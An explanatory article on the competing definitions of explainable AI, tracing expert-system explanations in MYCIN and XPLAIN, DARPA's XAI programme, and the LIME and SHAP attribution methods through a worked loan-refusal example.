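# Competing definitions of explainable AI: methods, transparent design, and ethics and governance

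## What has to be explained, and three answers to what explainable AI is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research and policy that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The idea predates the term's popularity. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) dates the start of the formal research field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on it. Computer scientists, lawyers and regulators now use the term to mean different things. Some mean techniques for explaining an existing model. Others mean a model that people can follow without help, or a wider effort to make automated decisions accountable to the people they affect. A bank or hospital can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

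### A model and a refused loan

A model here is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case, called features, into an output such as a score or a label. In machine learning, developers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The procedure runs the function on past cases, compares its outputs with what actually happened, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the errors are small. After that, developers usually keep the parameters fixed and use the model on new cases.

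Suppose a woman applies for a loan at an invented bank. The bank's model uses three features: her three missed payments, her debts as a share of her yearly income (50%), and that income (45,000). Her score is 0.35, and higher scores mean repayment is more likely. Approval requires 0.50, so the bank refuses her.

Suppose first that the model is linear, one of the simplest forms that Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cover in their survey of the field. A linear model starts from a baseline and adds each feature multiplied by a fixed weight. One that fits the case would be:

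score = 0.50 − 0.10 × (missed payments) − 0.60 × (debts ÷ income) + 0.01 × (income in thousands)

For this applicant that gives 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.35. Anyone who has the formula can redo the sum and see that debts at 25% of income would have brought her to exactly 0.50, and that one missed payment instead of three would have brought her to 0.55. Even a model this simple can mislead, because the weights are not a good guide to each feature's contribution when features are correlated, as Mumuni and Mumuni warn. People with heavy debts tend to miss payments, so training might give most of the weight to either feature and the model would predict about as well.

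The bank in the example, though, uses a neural network. It computes many weighted sums in layers, applies a non-linear step after each sum, and uses the results of one layer as inputs to the next. Say it has ten thousand parameters. Every feature enters every sum in the first layer, and the effect of one more missed payment depends on the applicant's income and debts. The score is still 0.35, and an engineer could recompute it from the file, but no line in the file holds the weight on missed payments.

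### Where opacity comes from

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that a company owns and keeps secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow it if the company released it. The bank's network is a black box because it is too complicated, so its route to 0.35 would be no easier to follow if the bank published every parameter.

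Surveys also disagree about what "black-box" and "white-box" mean. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a network "black-box" only if the user cannot see its parameters and architecture, and "white-box" once they are known. They add that this knowledge alone does not make the model explainable. For Mumuni and Mumuni, a white-box model is one designed so that people can read it. Das and Rad would therefore call a published network with a billion parameters a white box, while Mumuni and Mumuni would call it a black box.

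Some opacity depends on the reader. Ridley (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Adoption and Advocacy*, borrows a list of three barriers from the researcher Jenna Burrell: concealment, the user's limited technical understanding, and a mismatch between the way people reason and the way algorithms do. Only a reader who remembers school algebra can follow the linear formula above. For the same reason, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), define explainability only relative to "a certain audience". The three barriers also need different remedies. A statute or contract can end secrecy, and teaching or better presentation can help an untrained reader, but these do little to make ten thousand interacting parameters understandable.

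### Three definitions

On the methods definition, explainable AI is a field that promotes "a set of tools, techniques, and algorithms" for generating explanations that people can understand, as Das and Rad describe it. They treat an explanation as something produced in addition to the model's output. In their formal definition, the explanation for a model with *d* input features has *d* entries, each giving the relevance of one feature to the output being explained. This is called a feature attribution. The applicant would get three numbers, perhaps with the largest for her missed payments.

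Most such techniques are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and don't change the model. A local explanation concerns one output, here the 0.35, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how much missed payments count across all applicants. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, report Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that global explanations suit scientific understanding and the search for bias, while local ones suit the justification of a particular decision. Besides attributions, local explanations include counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Rudin's example is a refused borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Someone who holds the methods definition wants the bank to explain this output,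 but doesn't require it to replace the network.

The design definition calls for a different model. On this reading, explainable AI is a system built so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which match what the model computes. A short rule list, a points table, or the linear formula above would qualify. Rudin calls these models "interpretable" and keeps "explainable" for post-hoc work on black boxes, which she thinks should have no place in high-stakes decisions where a readable model does as well. By her own usage, then, she is defining the alternative to explainable AI. Surveys of XAI include interpretable models anyway (Mumuni and Mumuni begin their tour of methods with them), so "explainable AI" is also used in the design sense. For the bank, this definition means replacing the network with a model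 the applicant or her adviser could check.

These two camps differ most sharply over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can differ from it, which cannot happen when the model is its own explanation. Suppose an analyst builds a simple stand-in for the bank's network, and the two agree on 90 applicants out of 100. For the other ten, the stand-in explains a decision the bank never made. Rudin adds that the explanation may be unfaithful even for the 90, because a stand-in can reach the same answers from different features. If renters in the bank's records miss more payments than owners, a rule about renting might reproduce many of the refusals. The applicant would then be told that she was refused because she rents, even though the network has no information about housing.

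Mumuni and Mumuni describe an intermediate approach in which developers build the explanation into the model during training, for instance by having the network learn recognisable concepts along with the final prediction. They expect these explanations to be more faithful than those from post-hoc methods, but think the model may lose some accuracy.

The governance definition is the widest of the three and the hardest to define precisely. Its usual source is Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), which refers to "a new debate on explainable AI". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) gives their definition as "an initiative or effort made to improve AI transparency" and users' understanding. Under this definition, explainable AI is something people undertake, like the consumer movement. The wording states an aim but leaves open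 who owes what to whom. According to Gerlings and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada also argue that XAI supplies what auditors of algorithms need and a provable way to defend decisions as fair and ethical.

Ridley, a librarian who writes on AI policy, states the demand more fully in a later essay, *Explainable AI*, which argues that people should be able to act on explanations and challenge them, and that regulation should entrench explainability. The related terms are recourse, meaning what a person can change to get a better decision next time, and contestability, meaning the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same shift of viewpoint. It contrasts the questions of system builders (is it working as intended, does it comply with equality law?) with those of the person affected by the decision, who wants to know whether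 the treatment was fair and what to do differently. Under the governance definition, the bank owes the applicant an answer she can use, and somebody at the bank has to be accountable for it.

### Explaining, justifying and disclosing

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "why". When the applicant asks why she was refused, the bank might explain the decision by tracing what in the computation led to 0.35. It might justify the decision by giving reasons to think the refusal was right. Or it might disclose the model by handing over the parameters or the records of how staff built and tested it. People often confuse these three responses, but the bank can do any one of them without the others.

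If the three missed payments belonged to another customer with the same name, an explanation that put missed payments first would be perfectly faithful to the network, but the refusal would still be a mistake. Conversely, the bank might show that past borrowers who scored below 0.50 defaulted so often that lending to them lost money. That would at least begin to justify the cut-off, but it wouldn't explain how the network arrived at her score. Disclosing the network's ten thousand parameters wouldn't help her understand the score either. With COMPAS, disclosure would provide most of the explanation, if Rudin has read the documentation correctly.

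Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most XAI research treats explainability as a means of assessing whether an automated decision is justified. This seems right for the loan. A faithful explanation is valuable to the applicant largely because it shows her the grounds for the decision, which can turn out to be bad. She may see "three missed payments", for example, and know at once that they are not hers. It is less obviously right for engineers. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* lists improving a model and discovering insights as goals separate from justification, and a long global analysis that no borrower would read may serve those goals better.

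The mistaken identity also shows how recourse differs from contestability. Suppose the bank tells her, accurately, that she would be approved if she halved her debts. She then has recourse, and she may even pay down the debt and get the loan without ever learning that the bank has been holding someone else's record against her. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which facts the bank used, and a statement of the easiest way to get approved need not mention the false one.

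### How authors mix the definitions

Few authors keep to one definition, and papers that cite the same survey, by Adadi and Berrada, describe explainable AI as different kinds of thing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* cites the survey when describing it as an initiative or effort. *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping* cites the survey, along with other works, when describing it as "tools, techniques, and methods". *Explainable online health information truthfulness in Consumer Health Search* cites the survey when describing it as the ability of an AI system to explain its own decisions clearly. This last description does not quite match the definition of explainable AI as transparent design, since a vendor could give an opaque system that ability by attaching a post-hoc tool.

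Single papers also mix these definitions. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) first associates explainability with "initiatives and efforts" to deal with opaque systems, then adopts a working definition of XAI as AI whose results come with explanations. Das and Rad define XAI as a suite of techniques and credit it with improving trust, transparency and fairness, though a technique can serve those aims only if somebody acts on its output. Gerlings and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that the definitions differed enough to need conceptual alignment. Ridley complains that some definitions are narrowly technical while others cover only the social and political side.

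The bank could adopt a readable model and open an appeals desk in the same month, so *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* overstates the conflict, at least for the loan, when it describes researchers pursuing "incompatible goals" under one name. The harm comes when someone presents success on one definition as success on another. The bank would do this if it sent the applicant three attribution numbers and announced that its lending was now open to challenge.

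## Explanation as part of the program's design in expert systems, 1970s to 2004

Researchers were building explanations into AI programs about forty years before DARPA's programme. These programs were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write with the help of human specialists. Anyone who had the rules could follow how such a program reached its output, so it was already explainable by the design definition. But their builders found that users still asked "why?" and often got an answer that didn't help them.

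### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule the program was working on. His colleagues realised that displaying the rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking its current question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW.

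MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both depend on the program working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checks their conditions. If it lacks the facts to check a condition, finding them becomes a new goal, which it pursues through further rules or by asking the physician. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the history tree, MYCIN's record of this process. It lists each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and the reason any rule failed. WHY moves up the tree, from a question to the rule and goal behind it, and HOW moves down to the evidence for a condition.

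Their sample consultation involves three rules, given here in plainer words:

- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
- Rule 003: if the culture came from a sterile part of the body, and the organism shares certain properties with a member of its family, then it is that member (0.9).
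- Rule 027, of which the consultation shows only the conclusion: the organism is facultative (0.8) or cannot grow in oxygen (0.2).

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly to believe a conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

At question 15, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one it is asking about. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, because MYCIN needs to know the organism's family to identify the organism. The physician then types HOW about the claim that the organism is facultative, and MYCIN cites Rule 027 with its two numbers. When the physician types HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered the result, which ends the chain.

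MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have pointed to streptococcus and reported that the rule requires a round organism, while the patient's was a rod. If the invented bank used hand-written rules, its program could likewise answer a refused borrower by listing every rule that would have approved her and the condition she failed in each.

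MYCIN explained its rules faithfully because it printed the same rules it ran. Programmers built every rule from 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so they did not have to write a separate explanation that might stop matching the code. MYCIN's explanations of its rule interpreter, the part of the program that decides which rule to try and when, were less certain to stay accurate. MYCIN could not read the interpreter's code, and programmers had built their own knowledge of it into the routines that answered questions. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, the answers could have become wrong.

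*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the team's practical reasons for this effort. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, and in a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program. This reasoning resembles the governance definition, except that the explanation went to the physician and not to the patient. In the loan case, it would go to the loan officer.

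### What the rules left out

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, William Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975, when he had just joined the MYCIN team, he came across a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this fact, because it could apply the rule correctly without it.

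The gap became a serious problem when Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutoring program, GUIDON. A physician who already knows most of the rules may need only a reminder, but a student who asks WHY and gets the rule back has learned little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, distinguishes the trace MYCIN could give from several kinds of knowledge its answers left out. A trace shows which rules the program used. A justification, which Clancey calls support, gives the reason a rule is sound. A strategy is the plan behind the order of the steps. To state a strategy in general terms, a program also needs what he calls structure, such as a division of diseases into common and unusual causes.

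Justifications matter when a case is unusual, because someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception. Clancey notes that a physician who knows that the tetracycline rule protects children's teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child. A loan officer who knows that missed payments count because they usually signal a shortage of money could overlook three that were caused by a fault in the bank's own system.

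MYCIN's rules also left out its diagnostic strategy, though less obviously. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, and Rule 543 does the same for steroid treatment. MYCIN considered alcoholism first because it tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who looked for a medical reason for that sequence would have been misled. Elsewhere, the order of the conditions did reflect a reasonable plan for narrowing down a diagnosis, but the plan was not stated anywhere in the program. MYCIN established whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat.

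Single rules could mislead too. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. The age condition looks just like the medical ones, so a reader could easily conclude that age affects which bacteria an alcoholic is likely to have. The certainty factors in rules about causes had a similar problem. According to Clancey, they generally combined a probability with a judgement about how important it was to consider the diagnosis.

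Asking the experts for their reasons and storing them would not have been enough, because physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. A justification can also be extended indefinitely, and the one for tetracycline soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something they already know, which for most is the discoloured teeth.

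But a satisfying explanation can be false, as another of his examples shows. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that account, but it still helps students apply a correct rule.

### Writing down the plan and the reasons

To supply the missing strategy, Clancey reworked MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, which keeps the diagnostic plan separate from the medical facts. The plan consists of meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One meta-rule has the program pursue unusual causes if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, this leads to a group of bacteria for which a low white blood cell count is relevant evidence. Before asking about the count, NEOMYCIN asks the broader question of whether the patient's defences are weakened, as an efficient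 physician would. Because the plan is explicit, the program can show it to a student.

The conversion took many hours with the people who had written the rules, who had to reconstruct what particular conditions were for. It also did not solve the tetracycline problem. Clancey compared several expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none stored the causal models or statistics behind its rules.

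William Swartout, then at MIT, worked on that problem. In *XPLAIN* (1983), he compares an expert system to a person who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. The cake comes out well, but the cook can't justify the recipe. Swartout's test case was an existing program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. He did not analyse the results formally, but he saw three kinds of question: how the program worked something out, why its action made sense, and what its own questions meant. The program could answer the first kind by translating its code into English.

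When a user asked why the old program needed the patient's calcium level, it displayed that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. This was accurate, but it included nothing about how calcium relates to digitalis. XPLAIN's version gives the medical reason. For instance, when it requests the potassium level, the explanation is that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low.

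XPLAIN can do this because another program, the Writer, generates the dosing program and records its reasoning as it does so. The Writer uses a model of medical facts and a set of general principles for treating patients. One principle is for anticipating a drug's toxic effects. The Writer applies it by searching the model for any finding that can cause a dangerous change the drug can also cause, then adding a step that reduces the dose if a patient has that finding. For digitalis, the search finds low potassium and high calcium, and the Writer adds a step for each.

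To handle patients who have both conditions, the Writer then checks in the model that neither condition causes the other and that their effects are additive. If so, it applies the two dose reductions one after the other, each multiplying the dose by a constant. In Swartout's example, the constant for high calcium is 0.8, so a dose of 0.25 becomes 0.20. When the user types "why?", XPLAIN looks up the relevant part of the Writer's record and turns it into English.

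The extra work also exposed an error in the old program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema failed the Writer's test for effects that add up, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and learned that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys. The drug therefore accumulates, which calls for a different correction. Neither the old program's code nor an English translation of it would have revealed the error, because both showed only what the program did.

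### When a readable program fails its reader

The old digitalis program is the clearest example of how an accurate explanation can fail a user. For a patient with myxedema, it reported that it had added the disease to one list, removed it from a second, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the disease to a third list. Every step was true, but the lists were record-keeping, and the report didn't state plainly that the program was about to cut the dose by a third. XPLAIN lets programmers mark such steps so that maintenance staff see them but physicians, who are better served by a less complete account, do not. Swartout left open how a program should decide which account a particular user needs.

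Wallis and Shortliffe were also concerned that MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the questioner's aims or background. One of its rules recommends two antibiotics but omits the fact that they reinforce each other against certain serious infections. A novice may need this fact, which experts already know, to understand the choice. In 1980 Wallis began work on a prototype that rated rules and concepts for complexity to fit its answers to the user's expertise.

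An objection from Clancey and Swartout complicates the case for the design definition. MYCIN meets that definition, but they argued that a user of such a program could learn exactly what it had done and still be unable to judge whether that was reasonable. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to people who have missed three or more payments and have debts above 40% of their income. A trace shows an applicant both conditions, which is enough to reveal the error if the missed payments are not hers. If they are hers but she thinks the rule is unfair, she needs to know why the bank chose three and 40%, which the trace doesn't show.

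Clancey's work on MYCIN offers a good argument for readable models. He discovered what the system's rules lacked by reading them, and he credits their explicit form with making such criticism possible. However, he had years to study the rules and help from the people who wrote them, while a physician in the middle of a consultation or a borrower with a refusal letter has neither.

By 1993 Clancey preferred to treat justifications as a record of design choices and of what had been wrong with earlier versions, and no longer saw them as objective proof that a rule was right. He also argued that whether a system is a "glass box" depends partly on how its design fits the practices of the community that uses it. He described an exercise that has more in common with contestability than with a better WHY command. If he were starting again, he wrote, he would have medical students find cases in the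 clinic where MYCIN failed and explain why.

### The system that gave the field its name

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The 2004 paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a military training game in which a US Army captain directs about 120 simulated soldiers in a city. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso list among their influences Swartout's Explainable Expert System, which already had "explainable" in its name. They worried that trainees who could not see how their orders led to the soldiers' behaviour might blame the software for their own mistakes.

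After a mission, the player can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of that mission?
- How is the platoon organised for the task?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

The system answers from a log of the mission, whose thousands or tens of thousands of entries record each shot and every new or changed unit and task. It works through the log to reconstruct the situation at that point in the replay, then fills in a prepared English sentence. It might answer the first question by saying that the platoon is clearing a building and will secure the perimeter before assaulting. The menu is fixed so that every question has an answer.

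None of the five questions is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot tell a player why the soldiers must secure the perimeter before the assault, because the programmers stored the order of the steps without the reason for it. This is the same as the tetracycline problem. They favour generating behaviour from first principles and retracing the derivation, which is close to XPLAIN's solution.

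Early versions of the game also explained the actions of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players focused on platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. An Army evaluation in 2003 found that 60% of the soldiers surveyed thought the game had high training value, but its results did not cover the explanations specifically.

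In this paper, "Explainable AI" refers to the component that answers the questions, while a separate AI system controls the soldiers. The first system with that name therefore fits the methods definition better than the design definition. Its job was fairly easy, though, because programmers had already given every unit and task a meaningful name.

### What changed with learned networks

Expert systems fell out of favour in the 1990s, largely because experts' knowledge is often implicit and hard to write down, as Schwalbe and Finzel recount. Neural networks avoid that difficulty by learning from examples, but they lack what the earlier systems used to produce explanations. MYCIN had rules to translate, the Army game had named tasks, and XPLAIN had a record of the reasons behind each step. The bank's network has only its parameters, and even a complete log of its training would not show why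 missed payments should count against an applicant.

Even modern rule lists learned from data restore only the trace, because no expert supplied a reason for each rule. Clancey returned to the subject in DARPA's programme, where he worked on psychological models of explanation, according to his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. By then researchers had to work hard to get even an approximate trace from a network, whereas MYCIN's builders had obtained a trace by translating the output of a debugging command.

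## Methods for explaining finished models, 2015 to 2021

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. During those years researchers also published LIME and SHAP, which explain a finished model's outputs one at a time. DARPA had asked for something broader than these techniques, though critics later treated them and the programme as a single effort.

### What DARPA asked for

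DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. It wanted new or modified machine-learning techniques that produce "explainable models", and interfaces that present the explanations well, so that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user was someone who relies on a system at work, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. The agency cited the work on MYCIN and on the Army training game as precedents, but judged such early systems too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world.

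The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective applicants. His slides of the same title list six questions that users have about machine-learning systems. Two are about a single output: why the system produced it and why it didn't produce a different one. Three are about the system in general: when it works well, when it fails and when a user can rely on it. The last is how to correct a mistake.

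At the invented bank, a loan officer who asks "Why did you do that?" needs a local explanation of the applicant's 0.35. An officer who asks "When do you fail?" needs a global explanation, which might reveal that the network predicts badly for people who have just changed jobs. To correct an error, the officer also needs some way to change the system, an ability that Gunning's slides list as "extra credit".

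DARPA described three strategies for meeting these demands and left room for others:

- **Deep explanation:** change how a neural network is built or trained so that it learns features people can recognise, or train a second network to generate explanations.
- **Interpretable models:** use learning techniques that produce a readable structure, such as a rule list or a model of causes.
- **Model induction:** experiment with any model as a black box and infer an approximate model that people can understand.

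Of DARPA's approaches, only model induction is post-hoc by definition. Deep explanation can be post-hoc, as when researchers visualise the layers of a finished network, but it also includes changes to training. DARPA's examples of interpretable models included Bayesian Rule Lists, which Rudin had helped to develop. DARPA therefore did not define XAI as post-hoc explanation. It emphasised new models and mentioned better interfaces for existing ones as a further possibility.

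The agency wanted several strategies because it saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning illustrated this with a chart that showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the reverse. He labelled the explainability axis "notional", so the chart showed an assumed relationship rather than measured results.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes DARPA's XAI programme as funding "post-hoc techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM", with interpretable designs as an afterthought. It is doubtful that the programme funded LIME. LIME's inventors released it in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call for proposals, and DARPA cited it as an existing example of model induction. The LIME paper's acknowledgements mention a research centre that DARPA co-sponsored, but not the XAI programme.

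Gunning's programme update of November 2017 lists Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer, among the methods of the team led by Raytheon BBN. The other ten teams planned a variety of approaches. For example, a team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on interpretable models that did not use deep learning, while one at Texas A&M paired a deep model for prediction with a simpler one for explanation.

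Later authors often gave the term a narrower meaning than DARPA had. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from Gunning's definition but link explainability to post-hoc techniques. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) attributes a similar usage to DARPA, in which the term refers to techniques that generate an explanation for a model. DARPA's call for proposals doesn't support that reading, but the narrower meaning fits the two techniques described next.

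### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the model, so the same procedure works on a neural network or on a thousand decision trees. LIME relies on the fact that a complicated function can look almost linear close to a single case. A short formula may therefore describe the model well near that case, even if no short formula describes it for all cases.

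LIME works in four steps:

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME makes variants of the case by removing parts of it. It deletes words from a text, or greys out patches of an image. For the loan, suppose an analyst removes a feature by replacing the applicant's value with the average for past applicants.
2. **Query the model.** LIME runs every variant through the model and records the output.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Variants that resemble the original case count for more.
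4. **Fit a simple model.** LIME finds the short linear formula that best reproduces the recorded outputs, with closer variants counting more. The weights in that formula are the explanation.

LIME usually has to draw a random sample of variants, but three features allow only eight, so the analyst can try them all. Let M stand for the applicant's missed payments, D for her debts relative to income, and I for her income. Suppose the bank's network gives these scores:

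| Features with her real values | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.60 |
| M | 0.45 |
| D | 0.50 |
| I | 0.65 |
| M and D | 0.30 |
| M and I | 0.50 |
| D and I | 0.55 |
| M, D and I | 0.35 |

Suppose also that the analyst halves a variant's weight for each real value it lacks. The applicant's own case then has a weight of 1, and the entirely average applicant has a weight of one eighth. The best-fitting formula is:

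score ≈ 0.622 − 0.183 × M − 0.133 × D + 0.050 × I

Each letter equals 1 if the applicant's real value is used and 0 if the average is used instead. According to this explanation, her missed payments hurt her application most, her debts hurt it somewhat less, and her income helped a little.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

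Here x is the case, f is the model, g is a candidate explanation from a set G of simple models, and πₓ is the set of closeness weights. L measures unfaithfulness as the sum, weighted by πₓ, of the squared differences between f and g over all the variants. Ω measures complexity, for instance by the number of terms in the formula. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes L + Ω. A longer formula can follow the model more closely but is harder to read, so lowering L can raise Ω.

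The loan formula gives the applicant 0.356, while the network gave her 0.35. The gap arises because missed payments and debts interact. Missed payments alone lower the average applicant's score by 0.15 and debts alone lower it by 0.10, but together they lower it by 0.30, which a sum of separate terms can't represent. The weights also depend on the analyst's closeness rule. If the analyst had divided by four instead of two for each missing value, the weights would have been −0.190 on missed payments and −0.140 on debts.

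Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. The choice of parts used in the explanation can also rule out a correct one. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no set of image patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on readable classifiers, whose reasons could be checked directly. The classifiers judged book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words on average. This is a good result, but these models were simple enough to understand without LIME.

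They also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever it found snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

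Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, and no comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. Anybody could also recognise this flaw once it was highlighted, whereas a loan officer who learns that missed payments lowered a score can't tell as easily whether they lowered it too much.

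Another of their experiments was closer to a decision a company might face. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test and the second 88.6%, but on web pages from elsewhere the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers, which have nothing to do with religion. When the researchers showed people without machine-learning expertise explanations from both classifiers, most picked the one that worked better on the web pages.

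### Shapley values and SHAP

Since LIME's answer depends on a closeness rule that the analyst picks, it is natural to ask whether one choice is better than the rest. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answered with a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed different amounts. Imagine that the players join one at a time, in every possible order. Each player's share, now called the Shapley value, is the average of what that player adds on joining:

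φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not include player i. Here n is the number of players, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what the group wins by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. They define v(S) as the output one would expect knowing only the features in S. Replacing the unknown features with their averages, as in the LIME example, is an approximation that assumes independent features and a linear model. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the exact calculation gives the same eight scores for the loan. The calculation for missed payments is then:

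| Features already known | Score without M | Score with M | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 2/6 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 1/6 |
| I | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 1/6 |
| D and I | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 2/6 |

The weighted average of the changes is −0.175. The same calculation gives −0.125 for debts and +0.05 for income. The three numbers add up to −0.25, the difference between the applicant's 0.35 and the 0.60 the bank would expect if it knew nothing about her. Missed payments and debts in combination lower her figure by an extra 0.05, which the calculation splits equally between them.

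Shapley derived his formula from a few axioms about fair division. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out, they include symmetry (renaming the players doesn't change what each receives) and linearity (a player's share in two games added together is the sum of the separate shares). Lundberg and Lee use three properties that suit models better:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
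- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

They proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. The LIME formula above lacks local accuracy, since it gives 0.356. Methods that rely on a single order of features give attributions that depend on that order. If missed payments come before debts, each counts 0.15 against the applicant, but if debts come first, they count 0.10 against her and missed payments count 0.20. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes a related criticism of an earlier method for decision trees, whose attributions add up correctly but violate consistency because the method doesn't average over all orders.

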